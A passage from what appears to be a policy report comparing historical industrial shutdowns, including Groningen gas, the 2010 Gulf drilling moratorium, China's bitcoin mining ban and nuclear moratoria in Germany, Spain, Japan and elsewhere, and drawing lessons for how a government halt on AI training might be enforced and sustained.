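The oil companies changed course in 2017, after a court called for an investigation into whether NAM's staff were criminally liable for the damage. They wanted the state to set the level of extraction and legally require NAM to extract, which would shift responsibility for further quakes away from them. Liability can evidently lead an owner to ask for an order it would otherwise resist. In a 2018 agreement, the companies gave up any claim for the gas left in the ground and received a larger share of what remained to be sold. An ExxonMobil subsidiary nevertheless took the Netherlands to international arbitration over the closure in 2024.

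The promise was tested in 2022, when Russia cut its gas deliveries to Europe. Groningen still held about 450 billion cubic metres of recoverable gas, almost three times what the European Union had imported from Russia in a year. Other governments wanted the field to stay open, but in October the Dutch government capped production at 2.8 billion cubic metres for the year, according to Today in the Markets' *Dutch gasfield that caused earthquakes earned oil majors billions* (2023). A billion cubic metres of Groningen gas contains almost 10 million megawatt-hours of energy, so another 10 billion cubic metres would have brought in about €10 billion at €100 per megawatt-hour, which was less than the average European price that year.

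Few governments have given up so much money to maintain a shutdown. Even so, ministers kept the wells in reserve for very cold weather, and NAM briefly restarted a few of them in January 2024. That spring the senate postponed its vote on the closure law because of worries about supply, and passed it only after the responsible minister threatened to resign.

This fits the prediction that constrained states with strong administrations stop slowly and stay stopped. Residents could sue, and the regulator could publish advice that embarrassed the cabinet. However, Groningen is an easier case than AI in one important way, because the earthquakes were undeniable by 2018 and struck Dutch voters even when the gas was sold abroad. Supporters of an AI halt would probably have to defend it by citing a disaster that had not happened.

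### An oil moratorium in court

In March 2010 President Obama proposed opening more of the American coast to oil drilling. On 20 April the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and starting a spill that lasted nearly three months. On 28 May the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, ordered a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling, which stopped work on 33 exploratory wells. Wells already producing oil continued to operate.

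Hornbeck, a company that supplied the rigs, sued, and on 22 June a federal judge blocked the moratorium. He found no evidence that Salazar had weighed safety against the policy of leasing the seabed for development, or had considered any alternative, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Hornbeck Offshore Servs. v. Salazar* (2010). On 8 July an appeals court refused, by two votes to one, to suspend the ruling. Four days later Salazar withdrew the first moratorium and issued another, to run until the end of November. The new one defined the banned wells by drilling equipment instead of water depth, but covered much the same wells.

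Drilling did not resume after the industry won in court, as OMB Watch, a group that monitored federal regulation, had expected. A deepwater rig could cost about half a million dollars a day to hire and a well took months to drill, so few companies would start a well that a higher court or a new order could stop. Salazar lifted the moratorium on 12 October, seven weeks early, but his department had tightened its safety rules and did not approve the first new deepwater well of the kind it had banned until the end of February 2011. The stop lasted about nine months, three more than the original order had specified.

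In February 2011 the judge held the department in contempt for issuing the second moratorium (Environmental Law Reporter, *Hornbeck Offshore Services, LLC v. Salazar*, 2011). An appeals court overturned that finding the following year (Justia, *Hornbeck Offshore Services, et al v. Salazar, et al*, 2012).

A legally shaky moratorium can evidently stop work that takes months to pay off. It should also work on data-centre construction, where lenders may not want to finance a site whose permit depends on an appeal. It would work much less well on data centres already running, because their owners could resume training within hours of a favourable ruling and might need only a few weeks of access to finish a model.

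### Why Beijing closes whole groups of plants

Denise van der Kamp's *Clean Air at What Cost?* (2023) argues that China's mass factory closures are evidence of limits on the state's power, although they look like the opposite. She calls them "blunt force regulation", which she described to the Made in China Journal as the use of indiscriminate and inflexible methods, such as rapidly shutting companies, after long failures to control pollution.

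Ordinary regulation takes many steps. An inspector measures a factory's emissions, orders the owner to install a filter, checks that it runs day and night, and fines the owner if it doesn't. Local officials carry out nearly all of this, and many of them want the factory's taxes and jobs. They can falsify a reading or announce an inspection beforehand, and Beijing will probably never find out. Closing the factory reduces the work to one step that Beijing can check, since a demolished plant cannot emit anything. Van der Kamp's *Blunt force regulation and bureaucratic control* (2021) describes this mechanism, in which leaders regain control over officials by reducing the steps and resources that enforcement needs.

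Van der Kamp concludes that the closures are meant to scare bureaucrats into obeying central orders, rather than to deter polluters or get rid of surplus factories. She tests these two more common explanations beginning with a case from southern China. Her conclusion would explain why the closures are indiscriminate. An owner who sees clean plants closed along with dirty ones has little reason to buy a filter, but a local official learns that protecting a polluter may lead to the closure of the district's other factories. Using satellite data on pollution and her own records of enforcement by cities, van der Kamp found that the closures did reduce pollution but caused immense losses of jobs, revenue and growth.

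Forced cuts and closures strengthen Beijing's control over officials only temporarily. In the winter of 2017–18, Beijing told steelmakers in the most polluted northern cities to cut output by up to half from mid-November to mid-March. The following winter, with the economy slowing, it dropped the uniform cuts and left the details to local governments. China's steel output set records in both 2017 and 2018.

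If van der Kamp is right, a government that distrusts its local officials may find it easier to close data centres than to limit the training inside them. To enforce a cap on training, officials must see what the chips in each building are doing, and many of those officials work for cities that paid for the building. A closure is easier to check, because a satellite or an electricity meter can show whether the building is in use. Beijing could therefore enforce closures more reliably than a cap, but it would lose the data centres' useful work as well as the dangerous part.

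### The bitcoin ban

Bitcoin miners use specialised computers to guess the answers to puzzles, and the network pays whoever finds one first. China's share of the world's mining power fell from 75.5 per cent in September 2019 to 46 per cent in April 2021, before China banned mining, according to *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021). Some local governments had attracted miners with tax breaks and cheap electricity, but the central government had no such stake and worried about financial speculation and energy use.

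In May 2021 a committee of China's cabinet announced a crackdown on cryptocurrency mining. Sichuan province had been lenient towards miners, but on 18 June it ordered all mining to stop, as Ye and Feng reported in *China's cryptocurrency crackdown intensifies as Sichuan province orders a stop to mining*. The province gave the state-owned grid two days to cut off 26 mining farms. By 19 June the Bitcoin network's worldwide computing power had fallen to about 111 EH/s, from a weekly average of 127 EH/s, according to The Block's *Chinese bitcoin mining pools see further hash rate plunge on Sichuan shutdown*. It reached a low of 57 EH/s on 27 June.

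In September Beijing banned new cryptocurrency mining projects and made the ban part of how it judged local governments on saving energy, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021). It also told local governments to charge existing miners at least 0.3 yuan extra per kilowatt-hour. Sichuan added 2 yuan to a normal commercial rate of 0.6 to 0.8 yuan. Courts refused to enforce mining contracts, so a miner whose supplier cheated him could not collect damages.

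The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) estimates each country's share from the locations that miners' computers report. By this measure, Chinese mining was at zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to 30 EH/s in September, or 22 per cent of the world total. Nobody could have built that much hidden capacity in a month. The paper suggests that many miners probably never stopped, and disguised their locations with foreign proxy servers until they felt safe enough to use Chinese ones. The two months at zero therefore overstate the ban's effect. Miners also hid by using off-grid electricity and spreading their machines over many small sites.

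Other miners took their machines abroad. Rauchs reported that by the end of August the American share had risen from 16.8 to 35.4 per cent and Kazakhstan's from 8.2 to 18.1 per cent. By late December the network had almost returned to its pre-ban size. Kazakhstan then suffered repeated power cuts and began its own crackdown.

China has never lifted the ban, but mining there has gradually recovered. A Reuters report carried by GulfBase (2025) put China's share at 14 per cent in October 2025. Miners in Xinjiang had found electricity that the region could not send elsewhere, and some indebted local governments had built more data centres than they could fill. Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, estimates that China still had 12.2 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, or 115 EH/s, which made it the third-largest mining country. The decline of 8 per cent over the year came partly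 from enforcement in Xinjiang. China's legal industry had roughly 70 EH/s in the spring of 2021, according to the Cambridge figures. Five years into the ban, the hidden industry does more computing than the legal one did, though it probably uses less power because newer machines make far more guesses per unit of electricity.

A ban on AI use could fail in the same way, because the few chips needed to run an existing model are as easy to hide or ship as mining machines. Training a frontier model is harder to hide because its chips have to work closely together, while mining machines can run separately. But a mining machine is easier to identify because it only mines, while an AI chip may be training a model or serving customers.

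### The cuts Europe prepared in 2022

When Russia reduced its gas deliveries to Europe in 2022, Germany prepared to choose which factories would lose their supply. The government declared the first of its emergency plan's three stages in March and the second in June. At the third, the Federal Network Agency, the energy regulator, would have taken control of gas distribution, with homes and hospitals protected by law. The agency collected data from about 2,500 large users to decide on cuts, but refused to publish a ranking in advance. Companies and trade associations argued throughout the summer that their own plants were essential.

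Germany never declared the third stage. In August the European Union's members agreed to try to keep gas use 15 per cent below their five-year average until the end of March, and gave themselves the power to make the target binding. They never used that power either, and consumption fell by about 18 per cent.

High prices caused much of the fall in gas use, and a mild winter helped. By late August, European fertiliser makers had cut back about 70 per cent of their capacity, and some of them imported ammonia instead of making it from gas. Germany subsidised industry's gas bills, but only for up to 70 per cent of what a firm had used before. A firm kept the subsidy if it used less gas, so each unit it saved was still worth the full market price.

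The savings show that a state can get large cuts from industry without ordering them when a scarce input becomes expensive for everybody. A government that wanted to slow AI would have to raise the price itself, and the increase would affect AI firms less. Gas is most of the cost of making ammonia, but in Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model, doubling electricity prices reduces a data centre's lifetime value by less than 5 per cent. Europe's governments may also have avoided compulsion because they dreaded choosing between factories. They would face a similar choice if they had to decide which AI developers could keep their compute.

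### What made stops fast and what made them last

| Case | Did activity stop? | How fast? | Who was exempt? | How long did it hold? | What ended it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American cars, 1942 | Yes, almost entirely | Eight to nine weeks after entering the war | Military vehicles | Over three years | Victory in Europe |
| American gold mines, 1942 | Mostly; output fell by about four-fifths | Up to 60 days | Very small mines; upkeep | Under three years | The end of the war in sight |
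| Groningen gas | Yes | 11 years from the 2012 quake | A cold-weather reserve, until 2024 | Still in force | Nothing so far |
| Gulf of Mexico drilling, 2010 | Yes, for new deepwater wells | Within weeks | Producing wells | About nine months in practice | New safety rules and political pressure |
| Northern Chinese steel, 2017–18 | In part; cuts of up to half | On a date set months ahead | Mills in other regions | Four months | The date in the order |
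| Chinese bitcoin mining, 2021 | In part; some miners hid | About a month | None | Still in force, widely evaded | Nothing officially |
| European gas use, 2022–23 | Cut by about 18 per cent | Over several months | No order to be exempt from | One winter, then extended | New supplies and lower prices |

The 1942 car ban happened quickly and was easy to keep because carmakers had replacement work. The AI Futures Project proposes a similar switch for AI, moving chips from training to serving customers. Ford needed months to turn a tank plant back into a car plant, but a developer could return its chips to training the same day. Redirecting chips would keep the cost of a halt low for their owners, but officials would have to keep checking that the chips had not gone back to training.

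Compensation had less effect on how quickly governments closed industries than one might expect. The American government closed the gold mines without paying, and the legal dispute was not resolved until 16 years later. Compensation may matter more for keeping an industry closed. An owner who has accepted money for closing, as Germany's nuclear operators eventually did, has a weaker case for reopening, and a government that has paid would look foolish if it reversed the decision.

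The effect of the courts depended on who sued. In the Netherlands, residents and local groups sued, and judges pushed the government towards lower caps. In the Gulf, companies sued and the judge ruled for them. Companies would have the advantage in lawsuits over an AI halt, because they can easily prove what a month of idleness costs them, while a citizen suing to keep the halt in place would have to prove harm from a model that nobody had built yet.

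The Netherlands was able to close the Groningen gas field permanently by law because its owners could not move or hide it. China cut most reported Bitcoin mining within weeks but never eliminated it, because miners could move or hide their machines. AI developers fall between these cases, since they cannot quickly move a data centre that draws hundreds of megawatts, but they can move the chips inside it, and they can copy a finished model in minutes.

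## Nuclear moratoria: which lasted and which were reversed

Reactors, like gas fields, are hard to move or hide, so a government that closes a reactor can be fairly sure it will stay closed until the policy changes. Governments had financed, licensed or owned nearly all the reactors they halted. Some of those halts have lasted more than forty years and others ended within months, which makes nuclear power the best record of how long governments maintain a halt despite their own earlier investment.

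### Four democracies and one protest movement

In the 1970s, protesters across the rich democracies made much the same arguments against nuclear power but got very different results. Kitschelt (1986), in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*, compared France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany, and attributed the difference to the kind of state the protesters faced. He rated each state on how open it was to outside demands and how strong it was. An open state has many parties, a legislature independent of the executive, interest groups that compete freely and a workable way to build coalitions around new demands. A strong state, in a sense close to state capacity, has a centralised administration, a government that controls much of the economy and judges who depend on the executive.

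Kitschelt expected protesters in open states to work through official channels and those in closed states to turn to confrontation. Honda (1997), in *Political Process Approach*, sets out how much policy change he expected each movement to win. Forty years later, the predictions can be compared with events:

| State | Open or closed | Strong or weak | Policy change expected | What had happened by 2026 |
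|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Open | Strong | Much | A phase-out promised in 1980 and abandoned in 2010; six of 12 reactors closed |
| United States | Open | Weak | Little | No national ban, but very few new plants |
| France | Closed | Strong | Little | One plant closed in 2020; plans for new reactors |
| West Germany | Closed | Weak | Little | Every reactor closed by 2023 |

The scheme fits France well but fails badly on Germany, though one part of it helps explain the failure. Kitschelt expected movements in closed states to press for changes to the political system, for example by founding green parties. The German Greens entered parliament in 1983 and the national government in 1998, where they obtained the law that the protests had not. Honda mainly criticizes the scheme for treating states as fixed, when movements and politicians change one another over time.

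Kitschelt also thought that other scholars overrated the courts, noting that no appeals court in the United States or West Germany had ever permanently revoked a nuclear licence. Two years later, Germany's highest administrative court annulled the building permit for the Mülheim-Kärlich plant. The utility RWE had been running the plant commercially for about a year, and it never ran again.

### Germany's two exits

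The coalition of Social Democrats and Greens negotiated the first exit with the reactors' owners. The 2002 law banned new reactors and gave each existing one an allowance of electricity it could still generate, based on a working life of about 32 years. RWE received an extra allowance for Mülheim-Kärlich and in return dropped its claim for damages.

If a phase-out gives reactors an allowance in megawatt-hours rather than a closing date, their owners can delay closure by running them less. Before the 2009 election, some of the oldest plants spent long periods under repair or at low output, and critics accused their owners of waiting for a friendlier government.

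Germany's first nuclear exit law lasted eight years. In 2010 Angela Merkel's centre-right coalition extended the lives of all 17 reactors, until 2036 at the latest, according to the nuclear news agency NucNet (2021). The coalition had just lost its majority in the upper house, so it argued that the extension did not need the upper house's consent.

The extension lasted less than five months. On 14 March 2011, three days after the earthquake that wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, Merkel suspended the extension for three months. The authorities took the seven oldest reactors off the grid, and an eighth was already out of service. Two weeks later the Greens won enough votes in Baden-Württemberg, a rich industrial region, to lead its government. In June the national parliament voted 513 to 79 for a law with fixed closing dates, and the eight reactors never restarted.

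A court in Hesse ruled in 2013 that the state had broken the law when it closed RWE's Biblis plant under the three-month order, because it had not heard the company first. By then the new statute had been in force for well over a year. As with the American drilling moratorium of 2010, a legally weak order held long enough for a stronger measure to replace it.

The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the exit in December 2016 but ruled that the owners deserved compensation for some of their losses. In November 2020 it told the government to redo its compensation rules, according to Clean Energy Wire, a news service on German energy policy. For the settlement reached in March 2021, Clean Energy Wire lists €1.425 billion for Vattenfall, a Swedish state-owned company, €880 million for RWE, €80 million for EnBW and €42.5 million for E.ON's nuclear subsidiary, about €2.4 billion in all. The companies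 agreed to withdraw every lawsuit, including an international arbitration in which Vattenfall had reportedly sought almost €4.7 billion, according to Greentech Media.

Russia's cuts in gas deliveries in 2022 brought on the worst energy crisis in decades and tested Germany's second nuclear exit. Germany had three reactors left, due to close on 31 December. The Greens wanted to keep to that date as far as possible, while the Free Democrats, their coalition partners, wanted to run the reactors into 2024. Chancellor Olaf Scholz ordered a compromise that kept them running for another 15 weeks, until 15 April 2023, when they closed for good. The Netherlands made a similar choice about its Groningen gas field that winter.

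Germany's nuclear exit is still in force, although Friedrich Merz, who became chancellor in 2025, has called it a serious strategic mistake. In June 2026 former power station managers wrote to him that restarting the reactors was feasible and sensible, according to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026). They conceded that the present owners have no interest in doing so and that the law still keeps other investors out.

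### Spain and Austria: plants that never opened

Franco's dictatorship had planned about 22,000 megawatts of nuclear power in Spain. The Socialist government elected in 1982 cut that to 7,500. Its energy plan, which parliament approved in June 1984, stopped five of the seven reactors then under construction: two at Lemóniz in the Basque Country, two at Valdecaballeros in Extremadura and one at Trillo. One of the Lemóniz reactors was 90 per cent complete, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Spain's Nuclear History*. Work there had already stopped in 1982, after the armed Basque group ETA murdered two of the project's engineers.

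Spain's moratorium was provisional for ten years. In December 1994 a new law made it permanent and gave the plants' owners a right to recover their investment, with financing costs, according to a royal decree reproduced by the Ministerio de Consumo, the consumer affairs ministry. Consumers paid the compensation, about €4,383 million, through a surcharge on their electricity bills, according to the Spanish magazine La Marea (2015). The law also let the owners sell their right to compensation, and they sold it to a fund that raised money from investors against the surcharge. The owners therefore received their money long before consumers finished paying.

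From 2006 the surcharge was 0.33 per cent of the tariff, or about 17 cents on a €50 bill, according to La Marea. The fund paid off its last debts on 26 October 2015, according to the official gazette (BOE, 2016). A 1997 electricity law had opened power generation to competition and removed the bar on new reactors, but nobody built one.

Spain has had less success closing its working reactors. The Socialists promised in their 2000 election programme to close them in stages before 2015, according to Fedea, an economic research institute. Instead, in 2019 a Socialist government and the owners agreed to close all seven between 2027 and 2035. In August 2026 the same government let Almaraz, the first plant due to close, run until June 2030, according to Economía Digital's *El Gobierno renueva la autorización de Almaraz y prolonga su vida* (2026).

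Conservative parties won Spain's general election on 29 November, and the two largest, the Partido Popular and Vox, had both pledged to repeal the nuclear closure plan, according to Europa Press' *La derogación del cierre nuclear, promesa y reto* (2026). The plan may therefore end before it closes any reactors. Heatmap's *Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) quotes a Spanish industry representative who said in 2024 that Spain was following Germany as Europe's leading economy. Another country's example can evidently sustain a halt for a while, but energy costs after Russia's invasion of Ukraine made Germany's less attractive.

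Austria abandoned a finished nuclear plant. Publicly owned utilities had completed a reactor at Zwentendorf when Chancellor Bruno Kreisky put its opening to a referendum on 5 November 1978. He hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave conservatives who did not oppose nuclear power a reason to vote no. The no side won with 50.5 per cent. Kreisky stayed in office, and in December parliament banned nuclear power stations unless a referendum approved them. Supporters tried to reopen the question in 1980, and the owners kept the plant ready to start until 1985. Austria wrote the ban into its constitution in 1999.

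Austria is the clearest case of a state that stopped something it had already paid for, because it had spent nearly all the money and had yet to receive the benefits. In *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, which compares 18 rich democracies before the 1986 Chernobyl accident, Kolb expected anti-nuclear movements to do better where they only had to prevent a programme from starting, since abandoning an existing one wastes past spending and threatens more of the political elite. Denmark, Ireland and Norway, which never built a reactor, fit that expectation. Austria abandoned its programme despite having invested in it, after a referendum decided by about 30,000 votes.

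### California and Japan: waiting for permission

In June 1976 Californians voted by about two to one against a ballot measure that would have severely restricted nuclear power. Days earlier, the legislature had passed a milder law to head it off. The law forbids new reactors until the federal government has approved a way to permanently dispose of high-level waste. Utilities sued, but in 1983 the US Supreme Court upheld the law because the state had an economic reason for it, since a plant with nowhere to send its waste might become a financial burden on customers.

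The condition has gone unmet for half a century because the federal government has never opened a permanent repository. No one in California can meet it, so anyone who wants a new reactor there has to persuade the legislature to change the law. Wisconsin, Kentucky, Montana and West Virginia repealed their restrictions between 2016 and 2022. California has kept its own, but in 2022 its legislature voted to keep the state's last working plant, Diablo Canyon, open for five more years and offered its owner a loan of up to $1.4 billion. Closing the plant, which supplied nearly a tenth of the state's electricity, risked blackouts, whereas the ban on future plants caused no problems that year.

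Japan's shutdown was far larger, and no government ordered it. Its 54 reactors supplied about 30 per cent of the country's electricity before the Fukushima disaster in March 2011. Japanese reactors must stop for inspection roughly every 13 months, and utilities customarily seek the consent of the local governor and mayor before restarting them. After the disaster, the reactors stopped one by one for their scheduled inspections, and local leaders would not agree to restarts. The last stopped on 5 May 2012. Two ran again from that July until September 2013, and then Japan had no nuclear power for almost two years.

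The Japanese government that took office in December 2012 wanted to restart the reactors. Imported fuel to replace them was costing an estimated ¥3.6 trillion a year. But each restart required expensive sea walls, local consent and approval from a new, stricter regulator, and citizens could ask a judge to block it. In 2016 a district court ordered two reactors at Takahama to stop, and it took the owner a year to get the order lifted.

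By early 2026, 15 Japanese reactors had restarted, the latest at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant. Owners have chosen to scrap 21 of the original 54. A pro-nuclear government with a parliamentary majority has needed more than a decade to restart just over a quarter of the fleet.

### Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan: phase-outs that lost their majority

Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power in March 1980, a year after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. All three options on the ballot would eventually end nuclear power, and parliament set 2010 as the deadline. It also allowed the industry to finish the reactors it was building, so the number of working reactors rose from six to 12 during the official phase-out.

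Sweden closed only two reactors because of its phase-out policy, both at Barsebäck, across the water from Copenhagen, in 1999 and 2005. The state compensated the private owner, partly with a share in another plant. Parliament dropped the 2010 deadline in 1997, and in June 2010 it voted 174 to 172 to let companies replace old reactors. Four more reactors closed between 2015 and 2020 because power prices were low and the state taxed reactors heavily. Later governments scrapped the tax, removed the limit on the number of reactors and offered loans for new ones. In Kitschelt's scheme, Sweden should have found it easiest to turn a public demand into policy, and it did adopt the phase-out promptly. Carrying it out was difficult because the politicians who faced the consequences thirty years later had not made the decision.

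South Korea's phase-out lasted five years. President Moon Jae-in took office in May 2017 and suspended construction of two reactors, Shin Kori 5 and 6, that were nearly 30 per cent complete. He left the decision to a panel of 471 citizens, who studied the question for weeks. In October, 59.5 per cent of them voted to resume building, although a majority also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power. Moon accepted the result, ended plans for other reactors and closed an old reactor early.

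Yoon Suk Yeol, who won the presidency in 2022, reversed the policy within months, and two of the shelved reactors received construction permits in 2024. Yoon's successor, Lee Jae-myung, was less supportive of nuclear power, but his government confirmed in January 2026 that it would build two more large reactors.

Taiwan's government closed the island's last reactor after 25 years of trying. In October 2000, a newly elected president's cabinet stopped work on the fourth nuclear plant, Lungmen. The constitutional court found that the cabinet should have consulted the legislature, which the cabinet's opponents controlled, and work resumed after less than four months. A later government mothballed the plant in 2015, after large protests and a former opposition leader's hunger strike.

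In 2017 Taiwan's legislature passed a law requiring an end to nuclear power by 2025. Voters removed the requirement by referendum in 2018, but the closures went ahead because each reactor's 40-year licence ran out and the state-owned utility had not applied in time to renew it. The last reactor, at Maanshan, stopped on 17 May 2025, four days after the legislature amended the law to allow longer licences. In August 2025 a referendum on restarting it drew 4.3 million votes in favour and 1.5 million against, but failed because approval required yes votes from a quarter of all eligible voters, about 5 million. The utility has since been preparing a restart.

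### China: nineteen months

On 16 March 2011, five days after the earthquake that led to the Fukushima accident, China's cabinet suspended approvals for new nuclear plants and ordered safety checks. Construction continued on the more than two dozen reactors already being built. The cabinet lifted the suspension on 24 October 2012, with stricter safety standards and a lower nuclear capacity target for 2020 than planners had been discussing. This is roughly what one would expect from an unconstrained state with a strong administration, which can stop approvals within days and resume them when its leaders are satisfied.

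But the cabinet also said it would approve no inland plants before 2015, and it still has not approved any. Companies had spent billions of yuan preparing sites in Hunan, Hubei and Jiangxi, and officials in a county across the Yangtze from the Jiangxi site had publicly objected. The three provinces have lobbied for the plants ever since. The pause has lasted more than a decade and through a change of leadership without a statute, which looks like evidence against the prediction. It has required little sacrifice, though, because the coast had plenty of sites, and Beijing approved ten or eleven reactors there every year from 2022 to 2025.

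| Case | Did activity stop? | How fast? | Who was exempt? | How long did it hold? | What ended it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2011 | Yes | Eight reactors within days; the last after 12 years | Nine newer reactors, until 2015–23 | Still in force | Nothing so far |
| Spain, 1984 | Yes, at five unfinished reactors | At once; work at Lemóniz had already stopped | Working plants and two nearly finished ones | 13 years in law; nobody has built since | A law opening the market, without effect |
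| Austria, 1978 | Yes; the plant never opened | At once | None | Still in force | Nothing so far |
| California, 1976 | New plants only | At once | Existing plants and those with permits | Still in force | Nothing so far |
| Sweden, 1980 | In part; two reactors closed | 19 years to the first closure | Reactors under construction | 30 years | A vote in parliament |
| Japan, 2011 | Yes | 14 months | Two reactors in 2012–13 | Almost two years with none; most still shut | Regulator's approvals and local consent |
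| South Korea, 2017 | Work on two reactors; other plans shelved | About two months | Other working reactors | Three months for the two reactors; five years for the policy | A citizens' panel, then an election |
| Taiwan, 2016 | Yes | Nine years | None | Since May 2025 | Nothing yet; a restart is under study |
| China, 2011 | New approvals only | Five days | Plants under construction | 19 months; inland sites still barred | The end of a safety review |

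### What made a stop last

Laws did not protect nuclear moratoria for long when opponents could win an ordinary majority. Germany's first exit law lasted eight years, and Taiwan's phase-out clause lasted less than two. Belgium passed a phase-out law in 2003, kept postponing the hardest closures, and repealed the law in May 2025. Japan's shutdown was the most complete of these, but no law required it.

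The default outcome mattered more. In Japan, Taiwan and California, a reactor could not run, or could not be built, without a permission that was hard to get, so opponents of nuclear power could simply wait. Under Sweden's phase-out, reactors kept running until a government took the unpopular step of closing one, and governments kept finding reasons not to. If the same holds for AI, a rule requiring a new licence each year for training above some threshold would outlast a promise to shut data centres by a certain date.

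When governments have paid owners for a stopped nuclear plant, as at Lemóniz, Barsebäck and Biblis, the plant has not run since. Payment ends opposition from the owners, who have the strongest reason to fight a closure. German utilities were suing for billions on the grounds that the exit had wronged them, and their settlement ended those lawsuits.

The timing weakens this explanation. Spain's stop had lasted ten years before the law of 1994, and Germany's almost ten before the settlement of 2021, so compensation cannot explain why either lasted through its early years. Governments may also pay only once they are sure they will not change their minds. The safest claim is that, once a stop has lasted, compensation leaves nobody with a financial reason to reopen it.

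Compensation would also cost much more for AI. By TrendForce's forecast, nine cloud companies will spend roughly as much on buildings and equipment in a single day of 2026 as the whole German settlement. Spreading the cost over decades, as Spain did, would help with the size of the bill, but Spain's electricity customers had no choice about paying it. A government would need a similar captive source of revenue.

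Organised opposition is a better explanation of where moratoria began than of which ones lasted. France had large protests and kept building. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy*, a comparative study, concludes that neither critical public opinion nor sizeable protest is enough to change policy. Kolb's findings from 18 countries are compatible with this. Public opinion, splits within the political elite and institutional structure all mattered, and how much they mattered depended on what the movement was asking for. The moratoria that lasted had opponents of nuclear power in government, like Germany's Greens, or in a position to withhold consent, like Japan's governors. South Korea's was backed mainly by a president and ended with his term.

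Kolb also warns against concluding too much from this literature. Most comparisons cover four countries or fewer, nearly always drawn from France, Germany, Sweden and the United States. Adding Austria, South Korea and Taiwan helps a little, but nine stops are still too few to separate five possible causes that tend to occur together.

### Lost skills

A nuclear industry decays when work stops. Welders and reactor operators retire, suppliers give up their certificates, students choose other subjects, and owners who have begun dismantling plants cut up parts that nobody makes any more. In both the United States and France, reactors built after a long gap in orders ran late and over budget. Two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia, the first that an American utility had started from scratch in decades, opened about seven years late at more than twice their original price of $14 billion. France's reactor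 at Flamanville was 12 years late and cost about four times the first estimate. Neither country had banned construction, but the gap in orders caused these delays and overruns, and a moratorium guarantees such a gap.

The length of the gap seems to matter a great deal. South Korea could resume after five years because its factories had stayed busy with reactors under construction at home and four more for the United Arab Emirates. Sweden last started up a new reactor in 1985 and is now choosing between foreign designs.

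Dismantling is the bigger obstacle to restarting closed reactors, and engineers disagree about when it becomes irreversible. The German managers' letter relies on a report by the Radiant Energy Group, a consultancy, and Nuklearia, a pro-nuclear association. The report claims that up to 14 reactors could return to service, even where dismantling is well advanced, and that some could produce more power than before. It also calls for dismantling to stop and for restart preparations to begin in January 2027. Both groups want the restart, so their estimate is probably near the optimistic end. In the United States, owners are spending billions to restart closed reactors, including one at Three Mile Island whose electricity Microsoft has agreed to buy for 20 years, but they had barely begun to dismantle those plants.

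In the numerical example of a halt, an industry that shrinks while idle needs almost no penalty to keep it shut, and nuclear power is a good case of this. Some opponents of an AI pause cite Germany and fear that a pause would become permanent in the same way. The comparison fits chip factories best, because they depend on specialised staff and on suppliers with few other customers. It fits model training poorly, because the ability to resume would grow during the pause. Researchers who could not train a frontier model would keep experimenting on smaller ones, and the chips would stay in use serving customers.

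### Weak demand and rising costs

Many economists would say that most of this politics made little difference. On this view, utilities stopped wanting reactors in the 1970s, when construction costs rose and growth in electricity demand fell short of forecasts, and moratoria merely formalized a commercial decision. American figures seem to support this. Utilities ordered 231 reactors up to 1974 and only 15 afterwards, and the last order came in 1977, two years before Three Mile Island. Between 1970 and 1989 they cancelled 134 units, on which they had spent more than $15 billion.

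Those figures come from Delmas and Heiman (2001), *Government Credible Commitment to the French and American Nuclear Power Industries*, which draws a different conclusion from them. Delmas and Heiman accept that cost and demand contributed to the decline, but argue that part of the cost was political. A reactor took four to 16 years to build and had no other use, and regulators could change the rules during construction. A utility's cost of capital therefore depended on whether investors trusted the government not to change them.

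The model of American policy has three players, each with a position between pro-nuclear and anti-nuclear. A regulator proposes a policy, the courts interpret it, and Congress overrules any result outside the range it will tolerate. Before 1971 Congress was united and friendly to the industry, so the range was narrow and judges could move policy only a little. Congress then became more hostile and more divided, which shifted and widened the range. Judges could now move policy much further towards the protesters, and each ruling encouraged more lawsuits. Delays and legal bills rose, and lenders charged more for the risk. In France the president and ministries set policy, parliament followed, and protesters could get almost nothing from the courts, and utilities cancelled only two plants.

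Campbell (1986), in *The state, capital formation, and industrial planning*, adds that the French state could supply the industry with capital, which the American state was much less able to do. France went through the same oil shocks and recession as the United States, yet it built so many reactors that it had surplus electricity by the late 1980s, so demand alone does not determine whether a buildout continues when a state is willing to pay for it.

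A comparison of only two countries cannot rule out other explanations, such as France having little coal, oil or gas of its own. Kitschelt considered a version of this explanation, that states with weak energy industries protect nuclear power more firmly, but noted that West Germany and Sweden also had weak energy industries and could not copy France.

North and Weingast found that divided power and independent courts made the English Crown's promises believable. In Delmas and Heiman's account of the American nuclear industry, the same arrangements made the government's promise less reliable, because a well-organised opponent could use every one of them. If the American government promised to halt AI, developers opposing the halt would have far more money for lawyers than the anti-nuclear groups had.

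Whether economics or politics decided if a moratorium lasted depends largely on whether it applied to new reactors or running ones. Moratoria on new reactors needed little defending while nobody wanted to build. Spain is the clearest example, because its moratorium ended in 1997 with no effect, and the 1984 plan was partly a rescue for utilities that had borrowed heavily to build too much. California's condition has probably lasted in part because few utilities wanted to challenge it.

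Closing a running reactor, by contrast, destroys something valuable, because its construction is paid for and its fuel is cheap. RWE said the German settlement paid €33.22 for each megawatt-hour its plants could no longer generate, Greentech Media reported. At that rate, a year's output from a large reactor, about 10 million megawatt-hours, was worth some €330 million. The owners litigated for a decade, which they would not have done over plants they were about to close anyway. But in Sweden, four reactors closed because of low electricity prices and a tax after parliament had abandoned the phase-out, which had closed only two.

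Some nuclear moratoria lasted because nobody wanted to build. They are a poor guide to the AI buildout, which is much more like a booming industry than like the American nuclear industry of 1975. China in 2011 is a closer comparison because its electricity demand was growing strongly. Its pause on approvals lasted 19 months, and the only part that endured left companies free to build elsewhere.

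## Data-centre pauses from Singapore to Texas

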